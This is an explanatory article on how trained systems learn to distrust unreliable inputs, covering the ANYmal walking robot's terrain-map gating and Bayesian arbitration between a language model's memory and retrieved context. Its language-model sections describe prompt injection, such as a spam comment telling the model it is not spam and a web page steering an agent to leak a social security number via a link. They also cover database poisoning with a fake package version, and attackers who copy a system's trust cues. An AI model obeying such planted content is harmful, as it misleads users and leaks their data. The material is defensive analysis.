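# When an AI agent should distrust its own inputs and tool outputs

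## What it means for a system to distrust an input

Learned input distrust is the tendency of a trained system to discount one of its sources of information when that source seems unreliable. A system needs it whenever it has two sources on the same fact. A walking robot has a map of the ground ahead, built from cameras or a laser scanner, and sensors in its joints. A chatbot with web search has the pages it finds and what it learned in training. Usually the two sources agree, and the system can act on either. When they disagree, it has to act on one of them, blend the two, or hold back.

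In snow, a robot's depth readings can conflict with what it detects through its legs. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, walked a four-legged robot named ANYmal over snow, where its depth sensors either failed or placed the ground at the top of the snow while its legs sank below it. They also tested the robot on a block of opaque foam. The sensors registered the block as solid, so the robot prepared to step on it, and the foam gave way. The robot relied on its map until its foot made contact, then lowered its estimate of the ground height and kept the corrected estimate after lifting the foot.

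The same problem arises when language models process text. In May 2024, users of one search engine were advised to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the two answers to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article that the search had returned. They argue that the model had learned enough in training to reject both but repeated them anyway.

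A channel is any single source of input to a system, such as a camera, a joint sensor, a retrieved document, a program's output, or the model's own memory. Arbitration is deciding how much weight to give each channel when channels disagree. To distrust a channel is to give it less weight, which doesn't require the system to feel suspicious. An experimenter can test this by corrupting one channel, keeping everything else the same, and observing how much the system's behaviour changes.

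### Policies, language models and agents

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard loop, in which an agent passes its internal state to the policy, the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where a reward is a number that scores an action in a given state. Imitation learning instead trains a policy to reproduce a teacher's actions. Miki and colleagues used both. They trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with perfect information about the terrain, and then trained a student policy to match the teacher's actions from the noisy, incomplete readings that a real robot gets.

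A language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, and its context is the text it can read while in use. Retrieval searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the context before the model answers. A tool call works much like retrieval, except that the model starts it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the procedure. The model writes a message to a program, such as a web browser, and the program's output joins the conversation as a new message. Some tool calls also change things outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

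Murphy uses "agent" broadly, for anything with a policy, including robots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little to no human oversight. *RAISED* (2026) describes agents built on language models as either calling a tool or writing a final answer at each turn. The context for the next turn contains the user's request and every earlier action and result, so a false result from the second turn is still in the context at the tenth.

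### False content and hidden commands

Distrusting an input can mean doubting that its content is true or refusing to obey a command inside it. A system may be good at one and bad at the other.

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies false content that contains no command. In the study, agents answer programmers' questions by querying a database that records how a large body of code fits together. An attacker with permission to write to the database adds a record for version 99.0.1 of a software package, with a link to the attacker's own copy. An agent that has to find the latest version then reports 99.0.1. The agent reasons correctly in picking the highest version number on record, but its answer is wrong because the record is false.

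Prompt injection is the other case, in which an attacker places commands in content that a model was only meant to read. In one example from the *Model Spec*, a developer asks a model to label comments on a website as spam or not spam. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency, then tells any language model reading it that the comment is definitely not spam. The model should still label it as spam. OpenAI, writing about how it trains models to rank instructions, says that the model may follow the wrong instruction. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an agent, describes the failure as one of boundaries, in which a model treats untrusted data as guidance when it should use it only as evidence.

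The *Model Spec* gives quoted text, attached files, images and tool outputs no authority by default, so any instructions in them count as information. The rule has necessary exceptions. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, so the user has implicitly given that file some authority. *RAISED* gives the example of a web form that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored all instructions in tool outputs could not finish the form.

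An agent can distrust an input's authority to give commands or the accuracy of its information, and it has to judge these separately. A command is neither true nor false, so whether to obey it depends on who has the authority to give it, not on how accurate the channel is. A legitimate channel can still be wrong. OpenAI's rule treats a planted command as information but doesn't settle whether that information is true, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would still report version 99.0.1.

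Some attacks involve both a claim and an instruction. In another *Model Spec* example, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page recommends an instant check through a link that contains the user's social security number and income. The claim that this is how to check is doubtful, and the instruction to use the link has no authority. A model that recognizes either problem keeps the number private.

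### The odds that a channel is right

In October 2026, Pham Van and Tran published a fairly clean theory of doubts about whether an input is true. They wrote it for a language model with a retrieved document, but the arithmetic applies to any two channels.

A question has one true answer. The context supplies an answer and the model's memory supplies an answer. In a conflict the two differ, so at most one of them is right, and both may be wrong. Write E for everything the system can observe that bears on the matter: the wording of the document, how consistently the model gives its own answer, and so on. Bayes' rule then gives

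log [ P(context right | E) / P(model right | E) ] = log [ P(context right) / P(model right) ] + log [ P(E | context right) / P(E | model right) ]

with every probability taken among conflicts. The left side is the log posterior odds. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely to be right, positive when the context is the better bet and negative when memory is.

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how often each side is correct when the two disagree, before anyone looks at the particular case. It depends heavily on what Pham Van and Tran call the deployment, especially the context prior, which is the share of answers supplied by the context that are correct. A search over a company's own checked manuals has a higher context prior than a search over the open web. A single document is not enough to determine which of these situations the system is in.

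The second term, the evidence, is how much more probable the observations would be if the context were right than if the model were right. The robot on the foam block gets strong evidence against its map. A foot that meets no resistance at the mapped height is very improbable if the map is right and ordinary if the map is wrong, so a single step can outweigh a prior that strongly favoured the map.

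Odds show which of two answers is more probable, but not whether either is probable enough to give. Pham Van and Tran score a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability q of being right therefore scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average, which is better than abstaining only when q is above 1/2. So the system should give its most probable answer if that answer's probability exceeds 1/2, and otherwise say that it does not know. The rule descends from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a pattern recogniser should reject a doubtful case.

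The threshold of 1/2 comes from the scoring. If a wrong answer lost four points instead of one, the threshold would be 80%, which is closer to the confidence we would want an agent to have in a tool result before deleting files because of it. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers the system rates at 70% are right 70% of the time, so a ranking of the candidates is not enough. A robot in mid-stride cannot abstain as a chatbot can, because its foot has to land somewhere. Instead, it has a fallback behaviour, such as walking by feel, that it uses once it has discounted a channel.

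### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly from memory, and the context is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of each of the four cases. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a deployment in which an attacker has planted enough false documents that the context is right only 50% of the time.

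| Case | Context right 95% of the time | Context right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, so they agree | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Context right, model wrong | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Model right, context wrong | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In the first deployment, the context and the model's memory conflict on 24% of questions. When they conflict, the context is right about 79% of the time (0.19/0.24) and the memory about 17% (0.04/0.24). The context passes the threshold, so the system should follow it over its own memory, even though that memory is right 80% of the time overall.

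With the attacker active, conflicts between the context and the model's own answer rise to 60% of questions. The context is now right in about 17% of these conflicts (0.10/0.60), and the model's own answer in about 67% (0.40/0.60). The better choice has switched from the context to the model's own answer, even though the model hasn't changed.

Pham Van and Tran also give a shortcut for adjusting these probabilities to a new deployment. It starts with the log odds that the context's answer is right, adds the log odds of the new context prior, and subtracts the log odds of the old one. In the example, the context starts at odds of 0.19 to 0.05, or 3.8. The old prior of 95% is odds of 19 and the new prior of 50% is odds of 1, so the new odds are 3.8/19 = 0.2. That is a probability of one in six, or about 17%, which matches the direct calculation. A system that had learned its probabilities in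 the first deployment could be corrected for the second by adding one number to its log odds, provided someone told it the new prior.

In the table, agreement between the two channels guarantees truth, but this depends on the assumptions. If the model had trained on the same mistaken web pages that the search returns, the two channels would often agree on a wrong answer, and no conflict would reveal the error. In practice, agreement is only evidence of truth, and the more the channels have in common, the weaker that evidence is.

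### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

One possible fix is to weight the document by how much it disagrees with the model. A method called AdaCAD computes the model's probabilities for every possible next token twice, with the document in the context and without it. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The larger the gap, the more strongly AdaCAD pushes the answer toward the document. The rationale is that a large gap means the document contains something the model lacks.

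A large divergence between a model's answer probabilities before and after it reads a document sometimes means the document is wrong, but the error could also be in the model's memory, or in both. The divergence can't distinguish these cases because swapping the two sets of probabilities leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose the true answer is Lyon, and a model puts 90% on Lyon from memory and 90% on Paris after reading a document. Here the document is wrong. If the two sets of probabilities were reversed, the document would be right, but the divergence would be the same.

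Symmetry alone does not quite prove the point, because large gaps might still accompany bad documents more often than bad memories. The formal result also requires that, among conflicts, the size of the gap be statistically independent of which side is right. That premise has to be tested empirically. Pham Van and Tran tested part of it, the case of wrong contexts, and found the gap about the same whether or not the model's own answer was right.

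Where the premise holds, the evidence term in the odds formula is zero and only the prior is left. The best policy is then to treat every conflict the same way, by always taking the context, always taking memory, or always abstaining, whichever the prior favours. In the worked example at a context prior of 95%, following the context in a conflict scores 0.58 on average and following memory scores −0.67. At 50%, following the context scores −0.67 and following memory scores 0.33, so a rule loses a full point on average each time it shifts the answer from memory to context. If the rule makes this shift more often as the gap widens, most of the loss comes from the conflicts with the widest gaps.

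Evidence about one side in particular would help. The robot's foot provides such evidence about the map. For a language model, one candidate is how consistently it answers the same question when asked several times without a document that settles it. The assumption is that its answers vary less when it has learned the fact than when it is guessing.

### Every fixed rule is a straight line

Designers often decide in advance whether a model should favor its documents or its memory when the two conflict. For example, they instruct or train it to follow its documents, or to answer from memory and use documents only to fill gaps. Pham Van and Tran prove that any such rule has a limit that tuning cannot remove.

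Let p be the context prior, the probability that the context is right. A fixed rule's overall score is p times its average score when the context is right, plus (1 − p) times its average score when the context is wrong, so plotting the score against p gives a straight line. "Always follow the context" scores +1 when the context is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an overall score of 2p − 1. In the worked example, "always follow memory" scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 whether or not the context is right. The two lines cross at p = 0.8.

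A designer needs to know more than which side of 0.8 the deployment falls on, because near that crossing the commit rule gives a better policy than always following the context or always following memory. At p = 0.8, when the two conflict, each is right 44% of the time, and neither is right in the remaining 11%. Since neither answer has more than a 1/2 chance of being right, the system should abstain on conflicts and answer only when the channels agree. Under the example's assumptions, this policy scores 0.8p.

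| Context prior p | Always follow the context | Always follow memory | Answer only on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

A system that knew p would use memory up to p = 0.75, abstain on conflicts from there to about 0.83, and follow the context above that. At each p, its score equals the highest of the three lines, so its graph bends upward where the system switches rules. Each fixed rule matches this score in one range of p and scores lower elsewhere.

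A rule is fixed if its behaviour does not depend on p. Even a very large neural network that weighs hundreds of cues in each document can be fixed in this sense, and its average score is still a linear function of p. Training does not change this, because a system that learns to arbitrate from examples learns a compromise suited to the mix of good and bad inputs in those examples, and applies the same compromise where the mix is different.

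The theory's weakness is that it depends on p, which Pham Van and Tran leave the user to state, and few users could. A system that sees many questions might estimate p from the rate of conflicts, which in the worked example is 1 − 0.8p and rises from 24% to 60% under attack. This works when an attack affects half of all questions, but it would miss a narrowly targeted one. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues created 19 false entries in a database of about 42 million, too few to change the overall rate measurably, yet for the few questions those entries answer, the context prior is close to zero.

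### What an attacker changes

The straight lines and the shortcut for changing priors both assume what statisticians call label shift. The share of contexts that are right may differ between deployments, but right contexts must look the same in every deployment, and so must wrong ones. For example, if wrong documents tend to be sloppy in one deployment, they must be equally sloppy in every other.

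This is a reasonable approximation for snow and foam, which do not change their appearance when a robot learns to discount them. An attacker, by contrast, chooses how false content looks and can first study the cues that a system uses. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues begin their attack by surveying the database's naming conventions, then write false entries that match them. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) similarly defines a silent false result as one that keeps the expected format, reports that the tool ran successfully, and stays relevant enough to support a plausible answer.

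Suppose again that the model is right 80% of the time and the context prior is 50%, and that the system knows both figures. It has also learned that 90% of right documents look professionally edited, while only 10% of wrong ones do. A professional-looking document now contradicts the model's memory. The weights for "context right", "model right" and "neither right" are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the system gives the document a probability of 0.09/0.14, about 64%, and accepts it. But the attacker has made every false document look professional, so the true weights are 0.09, 0.40 and 0.10, and the document is right only about 15% of the time. The system would have done better without the cue, even though it knew the correct prior, because the error was in the evidence term.

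An attacker can also choose to poison questions about obscure subjects. The model's memory is right 80% of the time on average, but far less often on those subjects. The theory assumes that the memory's accuracy also stays the same from one deployment to the next.

The assumption can fail with no attacker present. When Pham Van and Tran moved their own system from database facts to passages of text, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. They point out that lowering the stated context prior still always lowers the probability of every answer that comes from the context, even when the resulting number is no longer accurate. An operator who fears poisoning can therefore still lower the prior, but this makes results worse in deployments where the documents were good. In the worked example, when the context is right 95% of the time, a system that relies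 entirely on memory scores 0.6, while one that follows the context scores 0.9.

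## A walking robot that learns when to ignore its terrain map

Until about 2022, the most dependable walking robots placed their feet without using cameras or laser scanners. They relied on proprioception, which means sensing their own joint angles, speeds and tilt. Such a robot finds a step by hitting it with its foot, which works at low speed and on low steps. Exteroception, which means sensing the surroundings by camera or laser, lets a robot lift its foot before it reaches the step, but it also adds a second source of possible error.

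Team CERBERUS entered ANYmal robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a search competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in tunnels, caves and urban underground spaces. The team's first controller relied on an explicit physical model of the robot and on sensor readings of the ground. *CERBERUS* (2022), the team's account of the early rounds, reports that poor terrain perception made this controller more prone to failure. The team replaced it with a neural network that controlled the robots without sensing the terrain ahead. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports that the new controller drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

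Miki and colleagues wanted a robot that could use vision to anticipate terrain and still walk as reliably as one without vision. Their controller reads a terrain map and learned when to discount it, without a hand-written rule.

### How a terrain map goes wrong

ANYmal's map is a grid of the ground around the robot, with one height for each cell. Software builds the grid from laser or depth-camera readings and needs an estimate of the robot's position to put each reading in the right cell. The controller then looks up the height at 208 points, 52 around each foot.

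Some errors start at the sensor. Water and other shiny surfaces can reflect the sensor's light away, so the map has no reading there. Glass lets the light through, and dust, fog or smoke can block it. With tall grass, as with snow, the sensor may work perfectly but report a surface that can't hold a foot.

Other errors come from the position estimate. If it drifts, a correct scan goes into the map at the wrong height. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how, in the competition's 2021 final, drift pushed one robot's map upwards until the supposed ground touched its knees. The map also stores only one height per grid cell, so it can't represent both a floor and a ceiling, and low ceilings left false obstacles in it until the robot came closer.

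Miki and colleagues imitated these faults in a simulator and trained a network to walk despite them, rather than writing a separate detector for each one.

### A teacher that sees the true ground

Training is split between a teacher and a student because learning to walk on rough ground by trial and error is hard even with perfect information. The teacher network learns how to walk, and the student network learns how to do it with bad information. Van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023) applied the same design to a two-legged robot in *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, and they point to earlier work in which direct training failed to converge in a reasonable time.

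The teacher gets the true height of the ground at all 208 points. It also gets privileged information, which is available in the simulator but which a real robot can't measure directly, such as the friction under each foot, the contact forces and the strength of any push on the body. It adjusts a regular stepping rhythm fifty times a second, changing the timing of each leg and the target angle of each joint. A reward with 11 terms favours walking at the commanded speed and penalises slipping, knocking a shin on an obstacle, jerky movement and wasted effort. A thousand simulated robots practise at once, and the terrain becomes harder as they improve.

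The student gets the same commands and proprioception as the teacher but none of the privileged information, and its 208 heights contain errors. The student controls the simulated robot, and at each moment training penalizes the squared difference between its action and the one the teacher would have taken in the same situation. Because the student is in control, its training data include the stumbles that a bad map causes and the actions the teacher would take to recover from them.

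### Three kinds of map

At the start of each practice episode, the simulator picks one of three conditions for the student's map.

| Map condition | Share of episodes | What happens to the heights | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 60% | Small errors | A good map in normal use |
| Large offset | 30% | The points around a foot shift together by a large amount | Position drift, or ground that gives way |
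| Near-total noise | 10% | Each point gets a large error of its own | Blocked sensors or a failed map |

The simulator also divides the terrain into patches and shifts the mapped height by a different amount in each. A robot meets this kind of change when it walks from a cleared path, where the mapped height is right, into deep snow, where it is too high. The errors start at zero and grow during training.

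The student's input doesn't include the condition. The student has to infer it from the map and its legs, and its only training signal for doing so is the teacher's actions. Suppose the map shows the ground 10 cm too high under the left front foot. A student that follows the map sets its joints for early contact. The teacher, which has the true ground height, extends the leg further. Training penalizes the student for the difference, which shrinks only if the student learns to give the missing contact more weight than the map. Later designers gave their robots more help. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a gate on labels that marked which camera images they had corrupted.

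Near-total noise is easier to detect than an offset. It produces a jagged surface unlike any real ground, so a network can reject it from the map alone. An offset preserves the shape of the ground around a foot, so a step mapped 10 cm too high still looks like a step, and the robot often can't detect the error until its foot makes contact.

The ratio of 60 to 30 to 10 acts as the prior in the odds formula. Before the student has any evidence about its current map, it does best by acting on the mix it met in training, where the map was good more often than not. Each condition lasts for a whole episode, so evidence builds up as the student walks. A map that was wrong at the last three steps is probably wrong at the next one, but the student needs a memory to use that evidence.

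### What the gate does

The student's memory is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a small network that carries a list of numbers from one moment to the next and updates it with each new input. Sanghvi (2022), in *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion*, a review of three controllers, sets out the calculation in three lines. With simplified symbols, they are:

b′, h_next = GRU(p, m, h)

α = σ(g_a(b′))

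b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ m

Here p is the proprioception, m is the map after a network has condensed it into a list of features, and h is the memory from the previous moment. The first line combines all three into a provisional summary, b′, and an updated memory.

The second line computes the gate, α. A small network, g_a, takes the provisional summary as input, and the function σ maps each of the network's outputs to a value between 0 and 1. Each map feature has its own gate value, so the gate can in principle let one feature through and hold back another.

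The third line builds the belief state, b, which is the student's estimate of its situation. It has two parts. A second small network, g_b, produces the first part from the provisional summary. The second part is the current map, with each feature multiplied by its gate value (⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item). A map feature with the value 2 becomes 1.8 if its gate value is 0.9, and 0.1 if its gate value is 0.05. The belief state and the raw proprioception then go to the network that chooses the action.

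The map therefore reaches the belief state by two routes: directly through the gate, and through the GRU, which takes m as an input before the gate has any effect. Closing the gate completely would still leave whatever the GRU had taken from the map. The GRU can also learn to discount the map by itself, so the network's distrust of the map could sit in the gate, the GRU or both.

### Reading the robot's estimate of the ground

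Imitation alone would push the belief state to contain whatever helps the student copy the teacher, in a form that no person could read. Miki and colleagues added a decoder, a network that takes the belief state and tries to reconstruct the true terrain heights and the privileged information, friction included. The student's training then minimises a sum of two errors:

loss = ‖student's action − teacher's action‖² + λ ‖decoded values − true values‖²

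The number λ sets how much the second error, the reconstruction loss, counts. This loss measures how far the decoder's output is from the true ground, so it is higher when the student passes on its faulty map. To reduce it, the student has to store a corrected version of the terrain in its belief state.

The robot can walk without the decoder, but researchers can run the decoder during an experiment and draw the decoded ground next to the map to see when the two differ. This is an unusually direct check on a system that learns to distrust an input. The decoder shows what information the belief state contains, but the network that picks the action may use only some of it.

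The estimate that minimises the average squared error is the mean of the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the map shows a 20 cm block, and there is a 75% chance that the block is solid and a 25% chance that the ground is flat. The best estimate under this loss is 15 cm, even though neither possibility puts the surface at that height. A robot can still act on this average, unlike a chatbot choosing between Lyon and Paris. A foot that aims for 15 cm is only slightly wrong if the block is solid, and it has time to react if the ground is flat. Averaging is much less attractive when one of the possibilities is a long drop.

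### Four tests with misleading input

Miki and colleagues tested the finished controller on a real ANYmal in four situations where its map was wrong or useless, and decoded its belief state as it walked.

The foam block is the clearest case of a false map. The decoded terrain stayed at the top of the foam until the foot sank in, when the robot had already chosen its foothold. Nothing available to the robot earlier could have prevented the error, because foam and solid blocks give the same readings and the map was usually right in training. The robot had learned to recover quickly and then remember the correction.

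A transparent block caused the opposite error. The sensors did not detect it, so the map showed flat ground where there was a solid obstacle. The robot walked as if the ground were level until it hit the block, then raised its estimate of the terrain height and changed its gait to climb.

Next the team covered ANYmal's sensors, so that the controller received random noise in place of a map, and sent the robot up and down two stairs. It bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed. On the way down its front feet landed hard, but it kept its balance and brought its hind legs down softly. With its sensors uncovered, the robot climbed without touching the upright face of either stair.

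The robot estimates its position partly from its legs, assuming that a foot on the ground stays where it is. On the slippery platform its feet slid, which threw off the position estimate and in turn corrupted the map. The controller responded to the low friction by stepping faster, and the robot walked by feel until the map settled. Sanghvi notes that the friction decoded from the belief state dropped after the robot slipped, so the belief state reflected the low friction as well as the bad map it caused.

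In the first three tests, the robot learned what the terrain was really like only by making contact with it. This is acceptable when a wrong step causes no more than a stumble. The tests also demonstrate how the robot's estimate changes, but they don't measure how often it would fail over, say, a hundred foam blocks.

### Steps, speed and a mountain path

A comparison with the earlier blind controller shows that the new controller does use its map. The four tests could not show this, because a controller that ignored its map completely could pass them all. Sanghvi reports that the robot with a map climbed steps of up to 32 cm, while the blind one succeeded in at least half its attempts only on steps of up to 17 cm. Above 32 cm, the robot with a map stopped climbing because it began to treat the step as an obstacle, and in some failed trials it tried to walk around it. On a course of steps,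 ramps, a raised platform and piled blocks, the robot with a map kept to its path and the blind one did not.

The map helped even on flat ground. A blind robot has trained on obstacles it can't see, so it has to walk as if it might hit one at any moment. With a map, ANYmal could tell that the floor ahead was clear, and it reached 1.2 metres per second. A robot that always distrusts its map is slow everywhere, including places where the map is right.

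The longest test was a 2.2 km hiking route on Mount Etzel in Switzerland, over wet rock, tree roots and slopes of up to 38%. ANYmal finished the route in 78 minutes without a fall. It made the 120-metre climb to the summit in 31 minutes, four fewer than the estimate for human hikers, according to *How robots learn to hike* (Elhardt, 2022), an article from the robot's home university, ETH Zurich. A person steered by joystick throughout, keeping the robot away from anything it could fall off, while the robot's controller decided where to put each foot.

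Sanghvi points out that the researchers compared the two controllers indoors but never ran the blind one on the outdoor routes, so nobody knows how much of the hike it would have completed. The hike shows that the new controller copes with bad maps in the field, but not how much its use of good maps helped.

In the DARPA final, the robots used the same controller without a joystick. Four ANYmals covered 240, 687, 311 and 500 metres in the one-hour scoring round, some of it through artificial smoke, and their team, CERBERUS, won. In a practice run two days earlier, one robot caught a foot in a railway track and pulled so hard to free it that the current drawn by its motors shut the robot down.

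The final also shows how learned distrust differs from a hand-written rule. When drift raised the ground in one robot's map to the height of its knees, the separate route planner could no longer find a path, because the map showed the robot standing somewhere impossible. The planner had not learned to discount its map. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* explains that the engineers had foreseen this problem and written a rule that cleared the map and restarted it whenever the robot's position contradicted it. The rule worked, but it could catch only contradictions that blatant and would have missed a map that was 5 cm too high.

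### What the gate contributes

α may not directly measure how much the robot relies on its map. Miki and colleagues tested the gate with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. They trained a second student without the gate and compared the two at different levels of map noise. The student with the gate did better when the noise was small, but the gate made little difference when the noise was large.

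This is the opposite of what the dial reading predicts. If the gate were the part that protects the robot from bad maps, removing it should do the most harm when the map is worst. The similar scores at high noise could mean that the gate shuts the map out and both students walk blind. In that case, the student without a gate must have found another way to ignore the map, probably through the GRU, which receives the map, leg and memory data together.

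The most likely explanation is that the gate mainly helps the robot use a good map more precisely. Without the gate, every detail of the terrain has to pass through the GRU, which also has to store past information and estimate friction. The gate adds a direct route for the current map, which is safe only if something can close it. On this view, the ability to discount a bad map is spread through the recurrent network.

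The published evidence is inconclusive. The researchers did not plot the gate's values, so we don't know whether α falls when someone covers the sensors. They also compared two separately trained networks, and the one without a gate had all of training to compensate for its absence. Switching the gate off in a single trained network is a more direct test. *REDACT* (2026) did this with a later kind of gate. When vines blocked the camera's view, its robot's success rate was 65.7% with the gate on and 39.0% with it off.

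The decoded terrain is a better way to monitor such a robot than the gate, because it reflects everything in the belief state, however it got there. A closed gate would not prove that the map had stopped influencing the robot, since the map can also influence it through the GRU.

### The edge of a cliff

Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may step off an edge and fall near a narrow cliff or between stepping stones. The edge hides the ground beyond it from the sensors, so the map has no information there, and the policy acts as if the surface continues.

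The training made this assumption reasonable to learn. Whenever the simulator corrupted the student's map, the robot was still on solid ground, with uneven surfaces, boxes, large steps and stairs. An unreadable map therefore meant a broken sensor over ordinary ground, and the right response was to keep walking. Sanghvi argues that the belief encoder also treats deep holes around stepping stones as a sensor failure and fills them in as flat terrain, which causes the fall.

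The two-legged robot gives some support to this diagnosis. Van Marum and colleagues trained it in simulation with the same belief encoder and the same three map conditions. It stepped over obstacles up to 30 cm high, while a blind version began to fail at 20 cm. But when they put a 50 cm deep trench in its path, the robot with the map tried to step into it and did worse than the blind one. Its map had only nominal noise, so poor sensing can't explain much of the failure. They suspect that the robot had met no dangerous terrain in training. If it had never learned to avoid holes, more accurate arbitration between the two channels would not have helped.

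A person who reaches an edge in the dark puts out a foot to feel for the ground. Miki and colleagues suggest that a robot could do the same if it explicitly estimated how uncertain its picture of the terrain was. Sanghvi also recommends this. The belief state that Miki and colleagues trained gives only one best guess for each height, so a confident guess of flat ground looks the same as a guess based on no information.

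Teacher-student training creates another obstacle, because the teacher always knows where the ground is. It has no reason to test a foothold, so a student that copies it never sees a careful probing step. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows the general problem with a simple example. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only a short distance, and the teacher it copies goes left half the time and right half the time, so it learns to step left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end. A sensible agent would pick one direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn back if the goal wasn't there, but the student can't learn this from a teacher that never does it.

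ANYmal's student has the same problem wherever it can't tell two kinds of ground apart. Its loss trains it to take the average of the teacher's actions on each. That works well when the ground might be 5 cm higher or lower, but at a hidden edge, the average of walking on and stopping short is still a step forward, which could take the robot over the edge.

*RAIL* (2026) describes this gap as irreducible when the teacher acts on facts that the student can't recover from its own observations. It proposes restricting the teacher to information that both can get. For ANYmal, that would mean the teacher couldn't see past the edge either. It would have to learn by trial and error whether to test the ground first, and the reward would favour probing if that prevented enough falls in the simulator.

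## Newer walking robots: shutting out bad vision or repairing it

In 2022, ANYmal could fall back on walking by feel because a robot can find a stair by bumping into it. Newer robots also jump gaps and climb platforms, where ignoring the camera can be as dangerous as relying on a bad image, because a robot that finds the edge with its foot may already be falling. Many of these robots skip the terrain map and feed depth images, which record the distance to the surface at each pixel, straight into a neural network.

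Designers disagree about what to do with a suspect image. Some ignore the camera and have the robot walk without vision. Others try to recover the image an undamaged camera would have captured, or discard only the damaged part.

### Switching to a blind controller

*RENet* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small four-legged robot two estimators, networks that summarise the robot's situation for its policy. One uses the camera and proprioception, and the other uses proprioception alone. Only one feeds the policy at a time.

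An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, decides which. It rebuilds images like those in the simulator well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the camera is showing something new. The researchers set the threshold at the largest error they had seen in simulator tests. To stop one odd image from causing a switch, the controller keeps a running score:

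P_new = 0.9 × P_old + 0.1 × x

Here x is 1 if the latest error is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The robot uses its camera while P is above 0.5. Starting from 1, P falls to 0.53 after six bad readings in a row and 0.48 after seven, so the robot stops using its camera after the seventh.

In simulation on flat ground, robots that always used the camera wobbled under mild noise and fell under severe noise, while robots that could switch away from it kept walking. But the autoencoder detects unfamiliar images, which aren't always wrong. On real stairs, it sometimes raised a false alarm when the robot was close to a step, because the real camera, unlike the simulated one, can't measure distances under about 10 cm.

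Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Com*, judged vision by its effect on the robot's walking instead. Their humanoid robot has one policy that uses a height map and another that walks blind. Two more networks predict how much reward each policy will earn, using only proprioception. When the robot hits something that wasn't on its map, both predictions drop, and if they drop sharply enough, the robot switches to the blind policy. The predictors never receive the map, so a bad one can't mislead them directly, but they also can't react until the robot has made contact.

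On a simulated course of gaps, hurdles and tall obstacles, with the map reduced to noise, the switching robot reached 84.8% of its goals. On their own, the policy with the map reached 48.7% and the blind policy 83.8%, so switching barely improved on the blind policy's success rate at that noise level. Switching helped more when the map was good, with the robot in unwanted contact with the terrain for 1.5% of its steps, compared with 2.6% for the blind one.

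### A teacher that practises blind

Wang and colleagues built a four-legged robot that uses a learned gate to shut out its camera. They also changed the teacher that the robot learns from. In 40% of episodes on ordinary ground, such as slopes and stairs, the simulator hides the terrain map from the teacher, so the teacher learns to walk with and without it. The teacher always has the map on gaps, beams and platforms.

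The student receives depth images instead of the map and uses them to predict the 64 numbers with which the teacher summarises the terrain. At random moments, the simulator corrupts the student's images for 0.1 to 5 seconds by blocking the whole image, adding noise or pasting in rectangles. It also hides the map from the teacher during this time, so the student copies an action that needs no vision. This avoids one problem with ANYmal's training, in which the teacher could always see ground that the student couldn't.

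### Predicted variance and the loss that trains it

The student also predicts a variance for each of the 64 numbers, which is its estimate of how large its squared error will be. Wang and colleagues train it with this loss:

loss = ½ × average of [ (z − ẑ)² / v + log v ]

Here z is the teacher's number, ẑ is the student's prediction of it, and v is the variance the student predicts. Dividing by v reduces the penalty for an error when v is large, while the log v term penalizes predicting a large v.

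If the squared error is 1, the bracket equals 1 when the student predicts a variance of 1 and about 95 when it predicts 0.01, so the loss heavily penalizes false confidence. If the squared error is 0.01, the same two predictions give 0.01 and about −3.6, so the loss also penalizes needless doubt, though less. On average, the loss is lowest when v equals the squared error the student should expect.

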